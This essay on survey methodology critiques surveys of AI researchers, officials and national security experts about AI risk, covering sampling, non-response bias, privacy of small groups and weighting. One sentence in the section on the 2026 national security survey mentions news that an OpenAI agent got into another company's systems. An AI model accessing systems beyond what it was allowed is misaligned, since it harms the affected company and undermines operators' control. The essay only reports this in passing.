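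| Interviews | Question a few selected people at length | They speak frankly, and the selection covers the main points of view | Reasons and the range of opinion |

Referral chains reach people who are not listed in any directory, and a colleague's recommendation can get an invitation past a gatekeeper. However, people with many contacts are more likely to be referred. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling in 1997, in work on drug injectors, to correct for this bias. The organiser gives a few initial respondents two or three coded invitations each to pass on, and everyone who joins gets invitations too. The codes show who recruited whom without anyone having to name a colleague to the organiser.

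Respondents also report how many eligible people they know. Someone with 20 contacts is about twice as likely to receive an invitation as someone with 10, so the analyst gives each answer a weight of 1/d, where d is the person's number of contacts:

estimated share = (sum of 1/d for people who hold the opinion) / (sum of 1/d for all respondents)

Suppose 100 company researchers answer. Fifty are worried about AI and know 20 eligible colleagues each, and the other 50 know 10 each. The unweighted share of worried researchers is 50%. If each researcher is weighted by one divided by the number of eligible colleagues they know, the weights add up to 50/20 = 2.5 for the worried group and 50/10 = 5 for the others, so the weighted share is 2.5/7.5, or 33%.

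This correction doesn't help if safety researchers invite only other safety researchers, or if nobody at one company knows anyone at another. Friends also tend to think alike, so 100 answers collected this way provide less information than 100 from a random sample. The method still seems worth trying with company staff because they can pass on invitations privately.

### Surveys of elected officials

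Elected officials are easier to list than other policy professionals because their names and office addresses are public. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 US state legislators, nearly all of them, in December 2021 and invited them to take a survey on state AI policy. Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, a 1.8% response rate that the team calls typical. The team counted offices, so some answers may have come from aides, which organisers can check by asking who is filling in the form.

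The respondents were fairly similar to state legislators as a whole, though slightly more of them were Republicans. The party mix is reassuring, but it is little evidence about their interest in AI, and the invitation named the topic, so it may have drawn legislators who already cared about it. If 5% of legislators had a special interest in AI and 35% of those replied, they would account for all 129 answers. With such a complete list, it might be better to pick 500 legislators at random and telephone every office. A 30% response rate would yield 150 answers, more than the mass email did, and enthusiasts would be much less likely to dominate the sample.

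*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reached officials through CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys elected officials for researchers. CivicPulse drew random samples of officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In 2022, 524 officials completed the survey, and in 2023 another 504 did. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, an increase of 18 points with a margin of error of about 6 points by the usual formula.

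The rise in support for regulation is more reliable than either year's percentage, because both rounds used the same questions and the same kind of sample, so any constant bias would cancel out. A shift in party membership can't explain the rise, because the share of Republicans, who supported regulation less, grew from 55% of respondents in 2022 to 59% in 2023. The 18-point change in one year also shows how quickly such answers can become outdated. Jacobson and colleagues published their results in January 2026, but surveyed their respondents before the release of ChatGPT.

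Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 40 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered six questions about AI in March 2026. The assembly has 132 seats, so the response rate was about 30% if every member received the questionnaire. The poll is short, anonymous and regular, which may explain why so many took part.

Legislators' aides are harder to list than legislators. Congress has about 12,000 aides, with an average age of 27, and people that young change jobs often, so any directory soon goes out of date. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the House and Senate aides who responded want a combination of federal and state AI rules. Applying that figure to all 12,000 requires evidence about how the survey recruited its respondents.

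### The 2026 national security survey

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, surveyed people with experience in fields such as intelligence, military planning and cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI before scientists agree that it is safe, supported the work.

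The methods chapter of *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the respondents as a convenience sample. The researchers started from professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes. They sent 350 invitations and received 111 completed surveys, 16 of them through interviews. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, and more than 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

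Their main answers were:

- 72% put misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three AI threats to US national security.
- The median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%.
- 96% said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, while 52% wanted a ban on AI in mass surveillance.
- 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept.

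The response rate of 32% is about twice ESPAI's in 2023, but it doesn't make the sample more representative. IST invited people whom it knew or whom participants had suggested, so the sample could have been biased before anyone answered. The sample size doesn't protect against bias either, although the report's foreword presents it as a protection. The methods chapter does warn that the sample may over-represent people who consider AI an important policy issue, and that the results probably don't apply outside the United States.

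The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) applied the 61% figure to broader groups when it repeated the result. The foreword refers to a majority of respondents, and the press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) refers to a majority of national security experts. The foreword is right only if at least about 91 of the 111 people answered both questions, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that many declined to name an acceptable level of risk. The press release's claim also covers thousands of experts who never received an invitation. The original figure is also easy to misread, because "at or above" includes anyone who estimated the risk at 5% and would accept 5%.

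The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) was also careless with the figure for loss of control. Its web page for *AI and the Future of National Security* says that 33% of respondents expected it within ten years, but 33% was the median probability they gave. The median would be the same if every respondent had answered 33%, and then none would have considered loss of control more likely than not. According to Mauro, Tkeshelashvili even said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen.

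The survey shows that dozens of experienced officials take the loss of control over AI seriously, but not what share of the national security community agrees with them. Comparisons between questions are somewhat more reliable than single percentages. The respondents might be more worried about AI than their colleagues and so support every restriction more, but that wouldn't easily explain why nearly all of them wanted human control of nuclear weapons and only about half wanted to ban AI from mass surveillance.

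Busy officials may need the eleven weeks that IST gave them to respond, but in a survey that long, early and late respondents will have seen different news. Mauro reports that the survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model. It closed shortly before news broke that an OpenAI agent had got into another company's systems.

### What 25 interviews can show

Severin Field, who ran the survey of 111 experts on existential risk, later led interviews about AI that automates AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere.

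Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through conference workshops. The other ten came through personal contacts and referrals. The team asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which is an easy way to keep referrals from staying within a group of friends.

Twenty of the 25 participants identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. This shows that the concern is common among researchers who have thought about the subject and exists in both companies and universities. The 80% figure can't be generalized to all AI researchers, because the team deliberately looked for people who work on the topic, and even a random sample of 25 would have a margin of error of about 16 points.

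The interview also steered participants towards automated AI research, which they had discussed at length before the interviewer asked how much it worried them compared with other AI risks. The UCL survey didn't prompt respondents about any particular risk, so its much lower figure for existential risk doesn't contradict this result.

Counts from interviews also depend on how researchers classify long, qualified answers. According to the article's abstract, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to keep such systems increasingly for internal use, while according to the results section, half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly expected companies to do so. Field developed the interview categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify the transcripts for its charts. Two people could have independently classified each transcript and reported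 how often they agreed.

Interviews are better for learning people's reasons than for estimating how many people share them. If 10% of a population would give a particular reason, interviews with 25 randomly chosen people would have only a 7% chance of missing it (0.9²⁵). The participants here weren't chosen at random, but the interviews did uncover an argument that a tick-box survey might have missed. In 18 of them, participants described automated research as a "meta risk" that amplifies the other risks, because it would speed up every dangerous capability at once.

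Field and colleagues also describe a divide between frontier companies and academia. With seven people in one group and nine in the other, even random samples could reliably detect only a gap of about 71 percentage points or more. The participants' own accounts are more useful. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, while one doctoral student said that academics who raised it risked looking like crackpots. If that is true, academics may also be less willing to admit in a survey that it worries them.

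### Recruiting at a conference

Recruiting at a conference that attracts companies, governments and universities may still reach few of the policy professionals and company staff missing from author lists. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) recruited mainly among attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They added volunteers from social media and authors they found through Google Scholar, and paid nobody. Of their 93 respondents, 66 worked in academia, 18 at non-profits, seven in industry and two in government.

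Bo and colleagues acknowledge that industry researchers were under-represented relative to their influence. The survey included seven industry researchers and 66 academics. Even if both groups had been random samples, a comparison could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 56 percentage points. The team sensibly compared disciplines instead, and found that technical researchers saw less advantage in studies with human participants than did social scientists and others in "sociotechnical" fields.

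They also argue that the true gap is probably larger, because people who dislike such studies were less likely to take part. That follows only if the missing sceptics were mostly technical researchers. If sceptics in every discipline were equally likely to stay away, the measured gap could be about right.

A quota would have dealt with the shortage of industry researchers more directly. The organisers could have closed the survey to academics after 40 responses and spent the remaining effort on company staff, paying them if their employers allowed it. They would still have reached only company researchers who attend a conference on safe and ethical AI or know someone who does.

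### Protecting people in small groups

Published percentages can expose a respondent even if the data contain no names. In the Ohio poll, 73% of Democrats wanted federal regulation of AI, 7% wanted state regulation and 20% were undecided. Given the Republican percentages and the total of 40 respondents, these figures are possible only if there were 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so the 7% was one person. Axios published too little about that legislator for this to matter much, but a more detailed table can harm a respondent.

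Suppose nine people at three AI companies say whether their employer takes too many risks. This invented table shows how many agreed.

| | Junior | Senior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Company B | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Company C | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 |

Anyone who knows which senior employee of Company A took part can tell that this person criticised the company. Deleting that cell doesn't hide the answer, because a reader can subtract the junior employees (1 of 3) from the company total (2 of 4). The answers of the two respondents at Company C are also revealed, since both agreed.

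The usual remedy is to set a minimum cell size and publish no figure for a group with fewer than, say, five people. Here the organiser could still publish the figure for the six junior employees and the overall total. But subtracting the junior figure (2 of 6) from the total (5 of 9) gives 3 of 3, which reveals what every senior employee said. The organiser can therefore publish only the total. This makes respondents safer, but readers can no longer compare companies or levels of seniority.

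Coarser categories preserve a little more information. With a minimum group size of three, the organiser could combine Companies B and C and report 2 of 4 for Company A and 3 of 5 for the others, but readers could not then tell whether B and C differ. The organiser would still have to hide the figure for the three senior employees because they all gave the same answer.

Details scattered through a report can reveal as much about participants as a table can. Field and colleagues list their participants only by type of employer and role, but they name the workshops where they recruited, and an appendix gives one doctoral student's university. IST promised confidentiality and hopes that other researchers will use its data. Its report mentions that the longest-serving respondent had spent 42 years in government. If a file of individual answers included that number, a former colleague might be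 able to find all of that person's answers to the survey, which had more than 70 questions. Recording "20 or more years" instead would hide them among nearly a quarter of the respondents with government experience, but analysts could no longer distinguish 20 years of service from 40.

A third party, such as a university, can hold the names and individual answers and give the organiser only summary tables. This may reassure company staff who don't trust the organiser or its funder. Outside researchers can still send code for the third party to run, but every analysis takes longer, somebody has to check each result for cells small enough to identify a respondent, and researchers can't easily look through the answers for mistakes. The third party needs to store payment details separately from the answers, because a $150 payment usually requires a name.

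## Testing whether a low response rate has distorted the results

When ESPAI closed in October 2023, 15% of the authors its organisers had reached had answered. The missing 85% distort the results only if their opinions differ from those of the people who answered. Nobody can check that directly, but organisers can calculate how large the error would be under different assumptions and then look for evidence about which assumptions are plausible.

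### Two formulas for non-response bias

Non-response bias has the same form as coverage bias, with the people who don't answer in place of those missing from the list. If W is their share of everyone invited, R is the average among respondents and M is the average among non-respondents, then

non-response bias = W × (R − M)

Suppose that 15% of invited researchers answer a survey and that 40% of the respondents are seriously concerned about AI. If 30% of the non-respondents are seriously concerned, the bias is 0.85 × (40 − 30) = 8.5 percentage points, and the true share among all invited researchers is 31.5%.

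A second formula shows where the gap between R and M comes from. Give each person a probability p of answering, and a value y that is 1 if they are concerned and 0 if they are not. People enter the results in proportion to their chance of answering, so the expected share among respondents is roughly the mean of p × y divided by the mean of p. Subtracting the true share, which is the mean of y, gives

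non-response bias = covariance of p and y / mean of p

The covariance is the mean of p × y minus the product of the means of p and y. It is positive if concerned people are more willing to answer, and zero if willingness is unrelated to concern.

In a hypothetical field, 25% of researchers are concerned about AI risk. Concerned researchers answer surveys 24% of the time and the others 12%, so the response rate is 15%. If p is a researcher's probability of responding and y is 1 for concerned researchers and 0 for the others, the mean of p × y is 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06. The covariance of p and y is 0.06 − 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0225. Dividing this by the response rate gives the bias, 0.0225 / 0.15 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points. As a result, 40% of respondents are concerned, compared with 25% of all researchers.

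Now suppose that better reminders double the response rates, to 48% among concerned people and 24% among everyone else. The overall response rate rises to 30%, but 40% of respondents are still concerned, because concerned people are still twice as likely to answer. A higher response rate reduces the bias only if it brings the ratio between the two groups' rates closer to one.

Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, combined 59 studies in which non-response bias could be estimated, for example because the sampling list already held information about everyone on it. They found that the response rate was a weak guide to the size of the bias. Kreuter, Pennell and colleagues (2008), in *Issues Facing the Field*, also call non-response rates poor indicators of non-response error, and complain that researchers and the public have learned to treat response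 rates as marks of quality.

The covariance also varies from question to question. With the same respondents, a survey could badly overstate concern about extinction and still measure use of a particular programming tool quite accurately.

### How far the true share could be from 40%

When few people respond, the true share who are concerned about AI risk could be almost anything unless we make assumptions about the non-respondents. If 15% of the people invited answer and 40% of those who answer are concerned, the concerned respondents make up 6% of everyone invited. The true share is 6% if no non-respondents are concerned and 91% if all of them are. The gap between these limits always equals the share of people who didn't answer, which here is 85%.

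| Response rate | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 98% |
| 15% | 6% | 91% |
| 60% | 24% | 64% |
| 70% | 28% | 58% |

These worst-case bounds are valid, but neither extreme is believable. It is more useful to ask how strongly opinion would have to affect willingness to answer. If concerned people are k times as likely to answer as the others, each concerned respondent stands for only 1/k as many people, and

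true share = (0.40 / k) / (0.40 / k + 0.60)

| Concerned people's chance of answering, relative to others | True share |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 31% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 3 times | 18% |

The selection can also run the other way. If the unconcerned were 1.5 times as likely to answer, the true share would be 50%.

An organiser can also work backwards to find the selection ratio at which a headline result stops being true. In ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction. Among all invited authors, that share would be below half, and the median below 5%, if people who gave such answers were more than 0.578 / 0.422 = 1.37 times as likely to respond as the rest. That ratio is not large, so the exact median of 5% is less secure than its repetition across several rounds suggests.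 The weaker claim that some people in the field take the risk seriously is much safer, because even with a selection ratio of 3, about 31% of invited authors would have given at least 5%.

Uneven response rates also tend to shift a small share by only a few percentage points. About 3% of the UCL survey's respondents named existential risk as their main worry. If people with that worry had been only a third as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 8%, still a small minority.

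### What a weak correlation does to a large sample

The formula that Bradley and colleagues applied to vaccination surveys comes from Meng (2018), *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, which presents it as an identity that holds exactly for any sample. The error is ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ, where n of the N people on the list answer, ρ is the correlation between answering and holding the opinion, and σ is the spread of opinion.

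A simple random sample of m people has a typical error of about σ / √m. Setting the two errors equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

m = n / ((N − n) × ρ²)

ESPAI had 2,778 respondents from 18,459 working addresses. If ρ were 0.05, the effective sample size would be 2,778 / (15,681 × 0.0025), or about 71. A random sample of 71 people has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, compared with the 1.9 points that the usual formula gives for 2,778.

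A correlation of 0.05 is about seven times as large as the correlation of about 0.007 that chance alone would typically produce in a random sample from a list of this length. In the example where 40% of respondents are concerned, a correlation of 0.05 would arise if 17.5% of concerned people and 13.8% of the others answered, a selection ratio of 1.27. A ratio of 1.5 would cut the effective sample size to 25, and a ratio of 2 to 8.

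Meng calculated that, with the very weak correlation found in a 2016 US election survey, answers from about 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Analysts usually calculate effective sample size differently, from survey weights. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that this version accounts for uneven weights but leaves out any bias that remains after weighting.

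Calculating ρ requires the true answer. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes how to solve the formula for ρ from the other values. For AI risk the true answer is unknown, so an analyst can only assume values of ρ and see how they would affect the results.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, objects that the framework omits errors other than sampling bias and doesn't help anyone judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. Both objections apply to surveys of AI practitioners. A badly worded question about extinction would produce errors unrelated to who answered, and a survey with a large but constant bias could still show opinion changing from year to year.

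### ESPAI's comparison with non-respondents

ESPAI's organisers checked for bias more thoroughly than most survey organisers do. They took random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and searched public sources for each person's gender, region, citations, employer type and PhD start year. The middle column of the table gives response rates relative to the rate for everyone invited, as published in the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues.

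| Group | Relative response rate | How the group's respondents differed in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 61% | Median extinction risk of 5%, the same as in academia |
| Women | 66% | Expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave 5% or more to extremely bad outcomes, compared with 58% of all respondents |
| Asia | 84% | Median extinction risk of 10% among those who took their first degree there, compared with 5% for North America and Europe |

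In the 2025 journal version, Grace and colleagues describe the first two figures differently, saying that people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. At a response rate of 15%, people in industry would be about 65% as likely to answer as the average person invited, and women about 70% as likely. The change hardly affects the conclusions, and the figures are imprecise anyway. If 10% of the 589 non-respondents were women, the 95% interval around the 66% would run from roughly 42% to 104%.

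The comparison largely rules out bias from under-represented groups. Such a group shifts a result by the drop in its share multiplied by the difference between its answers and everyone else's. If women made up 10% of the people invited but 7% of respondents, and their answers to a question differed from men's by 20 points, the result would be off by only 0.6 points. ESPAI probably slightly understates how worried the field is, because researchers in Asia were under-represented among its respondents.

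The citation figures don't settle whether seniority biased the results. Among respondents who had spent at least 20 years in their current field, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more, ten percentage points below the overall figure. If such people were less likely to answer, the survey would overstate concern somewhat. The organisers compared respondents and non-respondents on when they started their PhDs, but not on years in the field.

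The larger weakness is that none of these characteristics is an opinion about AI. Two professors of the same age, gender and nationality can disagree about the risk of extinction from AI, and the one who finds the subject silly may ignore the survey. Election polls show that this can happen. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined a large 2024 US survey whose organisers had selected respondents to match the population on known characteristics. The survey's estimates of Donald Trump's vote were still wrong by more than ten standard errors in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas.

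Organisers could compare respondents and non-respondents on something closer to opinion, such as whether they had signed an open letter about AI safety. Two widely publicised letters appeared in the months before the 2023 round, and their signatories' names are public. Matching those names against the whole invitation list would show whether signatories were more likely to answer. Organisers would learn little about how often sceptics answered, unless sceptics had also signed a public statement.

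### Skipped questions and people who left

Almost everyone who started the questionnaire finished it, so sceptics who quit halfway can't have moved the results much. AI Impacts also sees this as evidence about people who never started, arguing that if questions about extinction put many researchers off, more of them would have quit on reaching those questions. That is reasonable, but someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and expects $50 at the end has more reason to continue than someone reading the invitation has to start.

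A stricter test uses the 492 people who opened the survey without answering anything. Suppose they all left because they thought extinction implausible and would have answered below 10%. Including them would reduce the share answering 10% or more on the general extinction question from 47% to 40%. Many of them must have left for other reasons, so the real effect was almost certainly smaller. However, this test does not account for the more than 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

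### Did people with a special interest in AI risk drive the results?

People who care deeply about AI risk may also have been more likely to take part. ESPAI asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire described as a particular interest. Even if all of them had given extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and all were removed from the sample, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%. This group therefore can't be the reason that the median was 5%.

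AI Impacts reports that the median extinction risk among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the subject was also 5%. Grace argues that people who have hardly considered an issue are unlikely to let it decide whether they spend 15 minutes on a survey. This is probably the best of ESPAI's checks, because it tests a motive for answering and not only demographics. It still can't detect a milder effect, in which people who are vaguely uneasy about AI find a survey on its future slightly more appealing. Removing enthusiasts also doesn't bring back sceptics who refused to take part. And because answers cluster at 5%, two groups can have the same median but differ noticeably in how many of their members give 10% or more.

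The published figures on amount of thought contain an apparent error. It first appears in the preprint, and Grace and colleagues repeat it in the journal version.

| | Thought little (621 people) | Thought a lot (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving over 10% to extremely good outcomes | 68% | 41% |
| Median probability of extremely good outcomes | 10% | 15% |
| Share giving over 10% to extremely bad outcomes | 34% | 71% |
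| Median probability of extremely bad outcomes | 5% | 5% |

The paper elsewhere uses "greater than 10%" to mean 10% or more. The left column makes sense on that reading, but the right column doesn't. If 71% of a group gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 10% or more, the group's median couldn't be 5%. If only 41% gave extremely good outcomes a probability of 10% or more, the median couldn't be 15%.

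Swapping the 41% and the 71% removes both contradictions. It also fits the overall result that 38% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. With the published 71%, only about 2% of the roughly 970 people who had thought "a moderate amount" could have given that answer, which is hard to believe. With 41% instead, the figure for that group would be about 37%, which lies between the figures for the other two groups.

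The two numbers were therefore probably switched by accident, which anyone can check because the anonymised answers are public. A gap between 34% and 71% would suggest that people interested in the subject are much more concerned, so a modest surplus of them could distort the results. If the gap is between 34% and 41%, the same surplus would distort the results much less. On the separate extinction questions, the median was 9% among those who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less.

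### The dispute over ESPAI's response rate

In January 2024, a commenter called lilly challenged the survey in a comment on AI Impacts' forum post about the results. She argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and that this can't be ruled out when only 15% responded. She cited medical journals, which often refuse surveys with response rates below 60% or 65%, and described a consensus that rates under about 70% raise concerns. Respondents were probably also younger, worse paid and more often academics than people who ignored the invitation.

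Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought it implausible that people with one opinion were three times as willing to respond as people with another. He would have been surprised by even a twofold difference, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were about 1.5-fold, and he expected a similar difference between people with different opinions. In that case, a reported share of 40% might really be 30% or 50%. He added that non-response distorts comparisons between questions or between years less than it distorts individual results, and that a bigger problem was how little most respondents had thought about the subject.

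Grace made the same point about the invitation and asked why lilly's impression that most AI researchers are unconcerned should be less biased than a survey. Lilly said the impression came from conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom thought the survey results didn't match what colleagues said. The results were consistent with Christiano's impressions of academic opinion.

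Lilly was right that people in industry and highly cited authors were under-represented. But these groups gave much the same answers as everyone else, so their under-representation gives her conclusion little support. Meeting the journals' response-rate thresholds doesn't rule out distortion. The thresholds screen out some bad surveys, but at a response rate of 60% the true share could still be anywhere within a 40-point range, and Groves and Peytcheva's results give no reason to expect that results become reliable above a certain rate.

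Christiano's estimate is more useful because it can be applied to a result and debated. It is still an educated guess, because it relies on demographic differences in willingness to answer, and opinions about a survey's subject could affect response rates more or less than demographics do. In ESPAI, 47% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If either these respondents' group or the rest were up to 1.5 times as likely to respond as the other, the share among all the authors invited would be between 37% and 57%. That range seems a fair summary of what the survey can support, and it is much wider than the published margin of error.

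At least one prominent sceptic stayed away because of his opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear existential risk, and he objected to being told to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. But Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it for similar reasons. Margaret Mitchell, who also criticised the survey, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking for more work.

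In 2024, AI Impacts included a link that let people explain why they didn't want to take part in its survey. Twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research: advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Both reasons would tend to keep people who doubt extinction risk out of the survey, but so few responses can't show how common these reasons are.

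Grace mentions an informal poll suggesting that about 10% of non-respondents might decline because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. If it were 10%, and all of these people would have answered below 10% while the other non-respondents shared the respondents' views, the 47% would fall to 43%. If two in twelve non-respondents declined for such reasons, it would fall to 40%. These changes are modest, as Grace says, but a dozen volunteers can't establish the proportion. Even if they had been a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 48%.

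Grace also points out that the 2016 survey had a higher response rate and the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes, at a time when few people had heard of AI Impacts. The organisation's reputation is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but a bias present in every round could have.

### Comparing early and late respondents

The easiest additional test uses only the date of each answer. If people who reply after several reminders resemble those who never reply, the late answers indicate roughly how the non-respondents would have answered. Suppose that 8% of the people invited answer at once and 46% of them are concerned, while another 7% answer after reminders and 33% of them are concerned. Among all respondents, 40% are concerned. If the remaining 85% think like the late respondents, the share among everyone invited is about 34%.

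The assumption that late respondents resemble people who never respond is doubtful. Someone who answers after the fourth reminder may have been travelling, whereas Dietterich would not have answered however many reminders he received. News during the survey could also change opinions between the first answers and the last. A clear trend between early and late answers is a warning sign, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the results are not distorted.

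### Using random payments to test for bias

Randomly assigned payments give better evidence, because they show what kinds of people respond only when paid. Suppose an organiser offers nothing to one random group and $50 to another, with these invented results.

| | No payment | $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 10% | 15% |
| Concerned, among respondents | 45% | 40% |
| Concerned respondents, as a share of everyone invited | 4.5% | 6% |

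The $50 payment raised the response rate by 5 percentage points, and concerned people account for 1.5 of those points. So 30% of the people who answered only because of the payment were concerned, compared with 45% of those who would have answered without it. This would suggest that the survey overstates concern, and that people who didn't answer even when offered $50 may be less concerned still.

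The calculation assumes that nobody who would answer for nothing refuses when offered money. It also requires the payment to change the response rate, which Grace's earlier offer of $100 apparently failed to do. The biggest obstacle is sample size, because with about 1,000 people in each group, as in ESPAI's 2023 pilot, the margin of error on that 30% would be about 31 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 10,000 people per group, which is ESPAI's entire list. Even then, the test would measure only the people whom $50 persuades to respond, leaving out those whom no ordinary payment would persuade.

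### Following up a random group of non-respondents

The most convincing test is to choose a small random group of non-respondents and try very hard to get answers from them. An organiser might pick 300, cut the questionnaire to two or three essential questions, offer $300 each, and contact people by telephone or through colleagues. If everyone in the group answers, their average replaces the unknown M in the first formula:

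estimated true share = (response rate × share among respondents) + (share not responding × share in the follow-up group)

If 15% of the people invited respond, and 40% of respondents and 30% of the follow-up group are concerned, the estimate for everyone invited is 31.5%. Its margin of error is about 4.4 points, wider than the original survey's, but the estimate accounts for the people who did not respond to that survey.

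In practice, some of the 300 will still refuse. If 180 answer and 30% of them are concerned, the share of all non-respondents who are concerned could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, ignoring chance variation. The range for the whole list would be 21% to 55%, compared with 6% to 91% without the follow-up. Anyone willing to assume that the 120 who refused resemble the 180 who answered can use the narrower estimate.

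The selection has to be random. *Science and survey management* describes a US family survey whose organisers, in the final follow-up phase, favoured areas with many remaining cases and people who were more likely to respond. This tends to increase the final sample and lower the cost of each answer, as the paper notes, but it does less to reveal what the most reluctant people think.

Relying on a follow-up also means assuming that reluctant people answer as carefully as willing ones. *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?* (Olson, Feng and Witt, 2008) reports that survey researchers had worried about this for at least four decades without finding an answer. A researcher who agrees only to stop the phone calls might type 5% as an estimate without thinking. Switching from a web form to a telephone call can also change answers, especially if people hesitate to tell a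 stranger whether they fear human extinction. The organiser can measure this effect by giving the short version, using the same method as the follow-up, to a random group of people who have already answered the long one.

Paying 180 people $300 each would cost $54,000, about half of what AI Impacts paid ESPAI's respondents. An organiser with a fixed budget could cover this by inviting half as many people to the main survey. If ESPAI had done so, its usual margin of error would have grown from 1.9 to about 2.6 points.

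## Weighting answers and combining stakeholder groups fairly

Following up non-respondents is slow and expensive, so most organisers who worry about an unbalanced sample use weighting instead, counting some people's answers more than others'. Weights can correct a sample by making each group's share of the answers match its share of the population. Organisers can also use weights to decide how much each group ought to count, a judgement that population figures can't settle.

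In the earlier example, women were 10% of the people invited but 7% of respondents. Restoring their share to 10% would move the result by 0.6 points. Someone who thinks a technology affecting everyone calls for an equal say might instead weight women's answers to make up half of the total, which would move the result by 8.6 points. That choice may be defensible, but the result would no longer describe the people on the list.

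### Correcting a sample towards a known population

The simplest correction is post-stratification. The organiser divides the population into groups that don't overlap, and gives everyone in a group the same weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the respondents

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) used this method for a survey of 634 students at Middlebury College in the United States. The weights used the college's records of declared majors to bring each major to its actual share of students. The weighted sample closely matched the records on fields of study, but some demographic gaps remained.

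In a hypothetical population of AI researchers, 25% work in industry and 75% at universities. If industry researchers respond at 61% of the average rate, as they did in ESPAI's comparison of respondents with non-respondents, they make up 0.25 × 0.61 = 15.25% of respondents.

| Invented figures | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 25% | 75% |
| Share of the respondents | 15.25% | 84.75% |
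| Weight | 1.64 | 0.88 |
| Concerned about AI risk | 50% | 40% |

Weighting raises the share of respondents who are concerned from 41.5% to 42.5%, a small correction, as in the gender example. The two sectors would have to differ by about 51 points for the same weights to move the result by 5 points.

Weighting also makes the result depend more heavily on fewer people, which widens the margin of error. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect measures this loss:

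design effect = n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)² = 1 + CV²

Here CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example the mean weight is 1, so the design effect is the average squared weight, 0.1525 × 1.64² + 0.8475 × 0.88² = 1.07. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The loss of precision is small, since 1,000 weighted answers are about as precise as 930 unweighted ones. Giving women half of the total weight in the earlier example would produce a design effect of 3.8, and 1,000 answers would be about as precise as 260 unweighted ones.

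Weights are unreliable when groups are very small. Kolenikov (2016), in *Post-stratification or non-response adjustment?*, advises having at least 50 respondents in each group. ESPAI's first round, in 2016, had only about 22 women. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that women were 5.4% of 406 respondents and 10.0% of a sample of non-respondents. Correcting this imbalance would have meant counting each woman more than one and a half times.

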